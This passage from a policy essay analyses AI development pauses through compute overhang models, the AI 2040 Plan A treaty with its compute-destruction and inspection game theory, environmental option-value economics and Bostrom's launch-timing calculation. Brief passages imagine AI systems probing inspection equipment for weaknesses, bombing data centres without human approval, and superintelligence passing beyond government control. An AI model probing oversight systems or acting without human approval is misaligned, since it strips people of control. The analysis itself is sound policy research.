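Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model with capability F, t<sub>0</sub>(F) is the month in which a developer at full speed would reach that capability, and t<sub>0</sub>′(F) is the time it would spend per unit of capability at that point. γ is the rate at which growing compute speeds up research, and C measures the research capacity the developer gave up by waiting. The first term is the danger from keeping the current model during the pause. The second is the danger the developer avoids by spending less time at each later level. Step hazard doesn't appear because the developer still takes all the same steps.

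In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles each year, not counting any help from better models. After a 12-month pause at the start, development resumes at twice its original speed. By the end, it is only about 35% faster than it would have been at the same stage without the pause, because compute would have grown during that time too. The developer makes 18 months of progress in about 11 months, so the final model arrives only about five months late.

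Waiting adds only 0.0282 to the hazard because the first model is not very dangerous, while the faster finish subtracts 0.201. The total hazard falls by about 0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70.3%. This improvement comes entirely from the overhang. If compute had stopped growing during the pause, the same wait would have raised the risk by about 0.7 points.

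A later pause is less favourable because the model in use during the pause is more dangerous, while the saving in risk changes little. A 12-month pause leaves the risk unchanged if it begins at month 12.8 and raises it if it begins later. A permanent slowdown does worse than an early pause if nobody learns anything from it. When Gan limits research to 7.7% of the developer's compute instead of the usual 50%, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every level.

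These results depend heavily on the assumption that monthly step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. Under that assumption, a developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so the total stays the same. Belrose's argument implies that the assumption is wrong, because developers who rush have less time to test each model, which makes every step more dangerous.

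If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, the hazard after the initial 12-month pause in Gan's scenario would rise by about 0.29. The pause would then raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to nearly 78%, instead of lowering it to about 70%. If doubling the speed made each step only about 60% more dangerous, that would still roughly cancel the benefit of the pause. Nobody has measured this relationship, so we can't tell from the model whether overhang is harmful. Gan acknowledges assuming that speed doesn't affect a step's danger, and says this is where the usual worry about overhang would come in.

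The scenario's numbers are judgments too. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the early pause would lower it by only about 1.2 percentage points. The scenario also has no rival who could overtake the developer, a problem Gan addresses in a companion model of treaties, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

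What researchers learn during a pause could matter far more than overhang. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of 75% if a 12-month pause begins at month 1.5 and the developer moves its research compute into safety work, even though development again resumes with more compute. That result assumes a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose this rate to match another of the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody knows whether real safety research is nearly that productive.

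## Agreements designed so that a pause can be safely undone

When two rival countries pause and computing power keeps growing, whichever breaks the agreement first gains the most from the extra chips. An agreement could reduce that danger by getting rid of the chips if it fails. The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

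In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They hold back better methods but keep building data centres, so AI improves more slowly, mostly by using more chips. It reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and frontier development then stops until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

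### What would happen if the deal failed

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists reversibility as one of the four principles of Plan A. If the agreement between the two countries broke down, they would destroy the computing power they had added since it began. Most treaties provide only for a formal reversal, while Plan A is meant to secure an effective one in advance.

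Under the plan, nearly all new American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and China's would be in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its data centres, but it could wreck them as it left to keep its rival from capturing them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. One co-author argues that data centres far from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two sides might fight over them, or find them too costly to destroy and leave them running.

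Each country would also keep a protected reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal. In Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power by 2040, China 20% and other countries 45%, but their shares of the reserve would be 80%, 8% and 12% respectively. If the deal broke down, the American advantage over China would therefore rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1, roughly what it was before the deal.

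Even if every data centre were blown up as planned, the reserve would restore the balance in chips but not in knowledge. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so China would keep every method it had learned, and it would probably have caught up in chipmaking too. Davidson worries that if the agreement broke down, China would be much better placed to win the ensuing race than it is today.

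### How likely the deal is to fail

In a supplement to the plan about how the deal might decline, one co-author personally estimates that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the figure as roughly 48%.

If the risk were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year, and the deal would have a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. Some arms-control treaties did better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each lasted about thirty years, and New START lasted fifteen. But the informal halt to nuclear tests collapsed in under three years, and *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) describes twenty years in which the United States and Russia ignored, suspended, left or violated a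 wide range of agreements. The reward for cheating would grow faster under Plan A than it did under any of those treaties, so a forecast of around 50% seems reasonable. The risk would probably be higher in the later years.

The co-author who put the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown raises it to 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. Even if every breakdown ended in disaster, a 52% chance of the plan holding would give a 0.52 × 0.95, or about 49%, chance of a great future, more than twice the 20%. But the 95% is very optimistic. If a successful Plan A gave only a 38% chance of a great future, the plan would do no better in this worst case than having no slowdown. The same co-author sees about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the deal.

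### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that the threat of destruction would work. If an intelligence explosion lasted only a week or two, inspectors who needed several days to notice it could be too late. A country that broke the deal could also keep copying its newest weights and methods to a safe place, giving it a head start in rebuilding if it lost its data centres. It might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but people trying to strengthen the equipment need to look for the same weaknesses.

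Destroying the data centres could also take days. The cheating country might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the site. A rule against keeping troops near one's own data centres would help. But the arrangement gets harder once a third power can build frontier AI. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and the rest within that of the United States, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy its share, and China and Europe could cheat together instead.

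Davidson worries most that the wronged country wouldn't want to destroy its rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects its victim to fire back. Under Plan A, fear of retaliation would protect the cheat, because the wronged country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. China's share of the two countries' combined computing power would fall from 36% to 9%, just as a race began.

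The destruction would have to go well beyond data centres. If chip factories and robots survived, the cheating country could quickly rebuild, so Plan A confines those to zones that the rival can destroy too. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8% of Americans would have paid work in the mid-2030s. A president would therefore have to destroy the machines that did most of America's work, based on an inspection report. Davidson attributes the loosening of American chip controls to lobbying by Nvidia, and expects far stronger pressure against a decision like this.

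One possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop the bombing after a false alarm. Friedman argues that putting data centres in exposed places would be unstable even with people in charge, because a government that expected to lose them might seize or use them first. Countries with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait because the missiles are hard to destroy, but Plan A deliberately leaves data centres without that protection.

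### Whether governments would sign

According to Friedman, Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Friedman thinks the main obstacle is the balance of power the deal would produce. It would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China weak. Better inspections can't resolve this, because they only show whether each side is keeping to terms it has already accepted.

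The cold-storage reserve makes the deal easier for Washington to sign, since it could let China catch up during the deal knowing that the old American lead would return if the deal failed. But this also makes the deal harder for China to sign. A Chinese leader might ask why China should accept a return to a tenth of American computing power, especially if an American breach caused the failure.

American critics of arms control, such as the think tank National Institute for Public Policy (2026), reject the whole approach. The institute argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so China benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The institute also argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. That objection is stronger against limits on software than against limits on chips, which they can count.

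The plan would also be hard to carry out. Friedman notes that it needs to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, using inspection systems that mostly don't exist yet. Congress and the courts could obstruct an American president who tried to reorganise privately owned data centres. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host targets.

### Whether to limit chips or methods first

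Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly, since governments can add chips later far more easily than they can destroy them. Over the next few years, people will learn more about how well inspections work, how easily secret projects can hide, and whether governments would let AI systems enforce a deal. This makes it more valuable to start with the option that is easier to change later.

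The AI Futures Project prefers to add chips because spare computing power makes safer designs practical. Suppose a model that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much computing power as an equally capable model whose reasoning nobody can read. A country with plenty of chips could ban the unreadable kind and still make progress. Chips are also easier to police than methods, because methods leak.

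One co-author estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of total progress if companies published all their research and half of all progress came from better methods. The same figures imply a share of about two-thirds if all progress came from methods. The share would fall to about 14% if researchers had almost no outside contact, but outsiders could then hardly check their safety work. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, and designing software to run badly on chips outside declared data centres.

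Davidson's comparison leaves out that software advances are harder to undo in one respect: governments willing to pay could demolish a data centre, but they couldn't take back a method once people had learned it. Starting with software would keep more options open if secrecy held and only a few projects knew the new methods. If the methods spread, governments that later added chips would be adding them for everyone who had learned the methods.

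### How growing computing power shortens a deal

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long two countries would both prefer to stay in a pause that leaves their data centres intact. If inspectors catch one country cheating, the other restarts its own development, so the agreement depends on them catching it in time.

In Gan's example the weaker country, the follower, starts six months behind. It improves through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, and it has to rely on its own slower research. Let u be the ratio of copying to own research at the start. If the follower's own research doesn't speed up,

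catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is about 3.9, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up. Gan also fits the full model, in which research speeds up, to a catch-up time of twelve months.

During a pause that both countries respect, the gap between their models stays the same. But their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project by the follower would move faster if it started later. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. A later start would therefore give the leader less time to discover the project and respond.

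Gan then asks whether cheating would be worthwhile. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and it expects to have half the control unless one side breaks out successfully. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens to a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
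| It cheats and its rival responds too late | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, because its rival then restarts and both race. Suppose inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

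3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

Inspections cost each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, and m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The response time must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, after which one or both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

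If inspections cost half as much, the countries can afford twice as many, and about 3.4 months is enough time to respond. Cooperation then lasts through month 31.8 of the planned 36, after which the pause would end before a secret project could catch up. Other changes considerably shift the month when cooperation ends.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
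| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

These results are a problem for Plan A, which would help China catch up in both chips and methods. If the two countries became nearly equal, each would have less time to respond to cheating by the other. The planned pause would also last five years, compared with three in Gan's example. Joint safety research would help by making cooperation safer and so more valuable to both sides.

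Plan A's harsher penalty should also help. Gan doesn't calculate its effect, but suppose destruction left a cheating country with 0 instead of 1.0. Cheating would then stop being worthwhile once mw reached ln(3.2/2.5), or about 0.247. The countries would need only about 4.4 months to respond, and cooperation could last until about month 30. But the wronged country would have to be willing to carry out the destruction, and Davidson doubts it would be.

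### How much to trust Gan's dates

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, countries can cooperate even when inspectors would miss most cheating. At the start of the pause, the cheapest level of inspection that makes cheating unattractive would have only a 32% chance of finding a secret project in time. To raise that to 90%, the countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, at a cost of 5.2 each, more than three times what they would be willing to pay. A government that thought a successful breakout would be a catastrophe might not accept a 32% chance of detection.

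Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a full 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. At first the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, because responding would start the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after about six months the leader's threat to respond becomes believable. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. With a lower risk of 25% for development at full speed, countries have less to gain from cooperating, and cooperation holds for only the first few days unless inspections become cheaper.

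Davidson's worry about destroying data centres therefore applies to restarting too. Governments are most likely to agree to a pause if they are terrified of a race, but the same fear makes them reluctant to punish a country that breaks the agreement.

Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the cost of inspections is also assumed. The model covers one round of decisions, with no false alarms or renegotiation, and computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries do. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the example, though, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, even if a follower cheated undetected for all 36 months. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead to gain something, such as a military advantage.

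The time to respond shrank as computing power grew in every variation Gan tried in which the countries had any time to respond at all. That result is more dependable than the figure of month 18.9, which is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. A treaty that set a fixed standard for inspections, such as discovering any secret project within ten months, would be adequate at first but useless a year later.

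### Simpler agreements

Friedman would start with much smaller steps than Plan A, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and limited access to declared civilian data centres. These would be easy to undo, since either side could withdraw its concessions if the other stopped cooperating, and they would build some experience of inspections. They wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, so their value depends on whether governments have time to move on to something stronger.

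Finke proposes raising a limit on training compute in steps, which could make cheating less rewarding if the steps came often enough. In Gan's model, a follower's secret project that needs eight months to catch up gains no lead if the leader is due to resume in six, provided the leader can then move at least as fast as the follower's own research. But the steps would have to get closer together as computing power grew, coming less than 5.7 months apart after two years, which leaves little room for a long pause to do safety research.

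Capping chip production would directly slow the growth in computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a version that lets methods improve but severely restricts the supply of chips, and thinks this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The commenter gives no calculation, but Gan's model gives some idea of how a cap would affect an agreement. In Gan's example, computing power grows almost ninefold by month 18.9. If factories kept adding chips only at the rate of the first six months, that growth would take about 47 months. Cooperation could then outlast Gan's three-year pause, but not Plan A's five-year one.

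A cap would be fairly easy to lift, because the factories would still be running and their staff would know how to make advanced chips. Companies would need time to expand, which would prevent a sudden jump. While the cap was in place, permitted uses of AI would suffer, since hospitals and businesses would compete for the same limited supply of chips.

Another commenter proposed going further by destroying a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal if it collapsed. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given up their chips. The commenter thought such a project would probably be discovered, and that most of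 its chips would fail after about five years.

Dismantling the supply chain would make a breakdown of the agreement much less dangerous, but it would also make a mistaken pause far harder to correct. If researchers showed after two years that advanced AI was safe, governments could repeal the ban immediately and still wait 10 to 20 years for the chips.

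## Comparing the two kinds of irreversibility in one model

To decide on a pause, governments have to compare the error of pausing when AI is safe with the error of developing it when it is dangerous. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about land and pollution, and their methods also work for a simple model of an AI pause.

### Option value

Henry considered whether to cut down public forests for a ring road around Paris in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Planners don't know how much people will come to value the forests, so they often use a best guess of that value, the expected value. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher independently developed the same idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

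Suppose a government can build a road through a forest now or in ten years, by which time it will know how valuable the forest is. After that date the road will have a net benefit of either 10 or −6, with equal probability. Building now has an expected benefit of 2. Waiting has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 10 = 5, because the government will build only if the net benefit is 10. The option value is the difference, 3.

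Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max(B<sub>0</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>)] − max(E[B<sub>0</sub>], E[B<sub>1</sub>]).

B<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, and E is the expected value. The first term is what planners can expect if they choose after learning the answer, and the second is what they can expect if they choose before. The difference is never negative, because planners can always ignore what they learn.

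A positive option value isn't enough to justify waiting, though. If the road would also earn 4 in its first ten years, the government should build it now, because waiting would lose 4 to gain 3. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of keeping the land as it is. People who argue for an AI pause often mention only the value of learning.

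### Why irreversibility can favour either choice

Regulation can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that money spent on a policy may be impossible to recover, for example when it goes to equipment with only one use. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) describes the resulting tension for a government between cutting pollution early to avoid lasting damage and holding back to avoid spending money on pollution controls that prove unnecessary.

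In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls a policy's unrecoverable expense a sunk cost, which favours waiting to regulate, and its prevention of lasting damage a sunk benefit, which favours acting early. Pindyck also reports Kolstad's earlier result that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if a policy has no sunk costs, but that uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution if some of its costs are sunk.

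In one of Pindyck's examples, a government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant for $2 billion. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of damage a year, which may rise or fall unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the government would act once the damage reached $16, so it would act immediately. But if the damage typically varies by about 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32, because it can't recover the $2 billion if the damage later falls. With twice as much variation, the threshold is about $60. The threshold is lower for pollutants that take longer to break down.

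In Pindyck's model, the government can't cancel its policy to save money, which makes waiting to adopt it more attractive. A policy that a government can end is less of a commitment, and Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. For AI, the lasting damage would be a catastrophe, and the sunk costs of a pause would include the benefits people miss while they wait. Irreversibility therefore can't settle whether to pause until someone estimates the size of both.

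### A worked example

Suppose advanced AI is safe with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 100. Otherwise it causes a loss of 300. These numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. Developing AI now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

Now suppose a pause reveals which case holds. The government never builds dangerous AI, and it releases safe AI at a lifting rate of h a year, so the average wait is 1/h years. If it discounts later benefits at 5% a year, the pause is worth

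0.9 × 100 × h / (h + 0.05) = 90h / (h + 0.05).

The fraction h / (h + 0.05) is the average share of the benefit that remains after the wait. With no wait, the pause would be worth 90, so its option value would be 30, equal to the expected loss it prevents. At a lifting rate of 0.2, the average wait is five years, and the delay lowers the pause's value by 18, to 72, which is 12 more than the value of developing now.

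| Assumptions | Develop now | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting rate 0.2 (average wait 5 years) | 60 | 72 |
| Lifting rate 0.1 (10 years) | 60 | 60 |
| Lifting rate 0.01 (100 years) | 60 | 15 |
| Lifting rate 0.2, and people can undo half the damage | 75 | 72 |
| Lifting rate 0.2, and a restart has a 10% chance of catastrophe | 60 | 43 |
| Lifting rate 0.01, and the loss is 1,000 | −10 | 15 |

The pause is better only if the average wait is less than ten years. Nobody has measured the lifting rate for unneeded restrictions, so the example can't show whether a real pause would meet that condition. The result depends just as much on the discount rate. At 1% a year instead of 5%, the pause would be better for any average wait under 50 years.

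An average can also hide a small chance of a permanent ban. Suppose the lifting rate is 0.2 unless politicians make the pause permanent, in which case the pause is worth nothing. A one-in-six chance of a permanent pause lowers the value from 72 to 60 and cancels the pause's advantage. A one-in-six chance that officials wrongly and permanently reject safe AI would have the same effect.

If people could undo half the damage from dangerous AI, the loss would be 150 and developing now would be worth 75, slightly more than the pause. The case for a pause therefore depends on a catastrophe being hard to undo as well as bad. It also depends on a catastrophe being reasonably likely. With the original loss of 300 and a lifting rate of 0.2, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that AI is dangerous is above 6.25%.

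Restarting could itself be dangerous, especially if a compute overhang leads to a sudden jump. Let x be the chance that a restart causes the loss of 300 in place of the benefit of 100. Each such failure makes the outcome worse by 400, so the pause is worth

0.8 × 0.9 × (100 − 400x) = 72 − 288x.

Pausing is worse than developing now once x exceeds about 4.2%. This threshold is less than half the 10% danger the pause was meant to remove, because the delay already offsets much of the gain. Nobody knows how large x would be.

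A much larger loss makes the lifting rate less important. If dangerous AI would cause a loss of 1,000, developing now is worth −10, so a permanent ban, which is worth 0, and even a pause with an average wait of a century are both better. Restart risk still matters, because at a lifting rate of 0.2, never restarting is better once that risk exceeds about 9%.

### Rivals and imperfect learning

The example assumes that nobody else develops AI during the pause. If a rival built the same AI a year later, with the same 10% chance of disaster, the pause would only postpone the gamble. It would be worth about 57 to the world instead of 60, and the rival might keep most of the benefits.

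A country's own safety rules can make the world less safe if its rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a monthly cap on risk and a rule that developers must do their research with older models. In its scenario, both rules lower the risk from the leading country's own AI but raise the total risk. They slow the leader mostly in the late stages, so the follower can catch up when the systems are very powerful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It models a race in which winning gives a state an advantage over its rival, but uncontrolled superintelligence harms both. If that harm is large enough compared with the value of winning, a moratorium can be in each state's own interest.

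The example also assumes that the pause always reveals whether AI is safe. If people learned nothing and eventually released AI anyway, the pause would be worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. For the pause to match the 60 from developing now, researchers would have to recognise at least half of dangerous systems before release, without rejecting any safe ones.

People can learn about a technology by waiting or by using it, and a complete halt allows only the first. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that doesn't know what a company has learned or how much harm it is willing to risk. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy does better in the worst case.

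They also prove that it is the only one of these worst-case policies that the regulator never has reason to abandon partway through. That would help get restrictions lifted on time, since the regulator would not need to bind itself in advance. But the proof assumes a regulator that wants only what is best for society, so it doesn't cover officials who would take the blame for a disaster, or companies that lobby them.

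The example understates the value of a pause in one way, because it assumes researchers can detect dangerous AI but never fix it. If they could always make it safe by the time the pause ended, the pause would be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 instead of 72. How soon they could do this depends on how productive safety research is.

In a scenario from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, researchers must make the final model about 57 times safer to meet a monthly limit on risk. This would take at least 17 months even if they used all the available computing power, and competition sets a deadline of 30 months. If their work were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. A government that promised to end a pause on time might therefore have to accept more risk than it had intended.

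### Bostrom's calculation

At today's death rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. Discounting accounts for the delay in AI's benefits, but these people would never receive them. Bostrom assumes that a person now alive has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Adding this to the 5% discount rate lowers the value of the five-year pause from 72 to about 65, which is still higher than the value of developing now.

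Bostrom reaches a very different answer mainly because he counts only people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

On this view, a catastrophe costs each person 40 years, while success adds 1,360. In the worked example, that would shrink the loss from 300 to about 3. Developing now would then be worth 89.7, easily more than a five-year pause, even if the pause made all AI safe. Someone who also counts future generations might put the loss far above 300. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about what a catastrophe would destroy, and better evidence about how laws end would not resolve it. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says he left out the analysis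 aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's future, and that it would matter for deciding what is best overall.

His conclusion isn't always to launch immediately. If waiting makes AI safer, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast that risk falls. With a starting risk of 50%, his simplest formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
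| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths that happen in the meantime if the risk falls very slowly, and it soon becomes unnecessary if the risk falls very fast. With the worked example's starting risk of 10%, the formula gives a recommended wait of zero if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 19 months if it halves each year.

Bostrom's preference for a late pause comes from a more detailed version, in which testing the actual system brings smaller gains as researchers solve the easier problems. The best pause usually lasts months or a few years. When he adds a series of safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, with no fixed date. This amounts to a high lifting rate for safe AI, and it works only if leaders follow the test results.

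Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour speed in the early stages but says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

One reason is that his models assume a decision-maker can simply set the launch date. He separately discusses pauses that backfire or never end, and gives no probabilities for them. Some of these failures would affect later decisions. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another when it would help more. A pause with an exemption for national security could move development into the military, where outsiders would have less oversight. In an extreme case, a pause could last until consumer hardware could run superintelligence, at which point governments could no longer control it.

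Bostrom also explains how a pause could go on indefinitely even if nobody procrastinates. The people who influence the decision might usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they could gain personally from waiting a few decades for safer AI. By then, others in the same position would have replaced them and could make the same choice. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement turns people against the idea of superintelligence.
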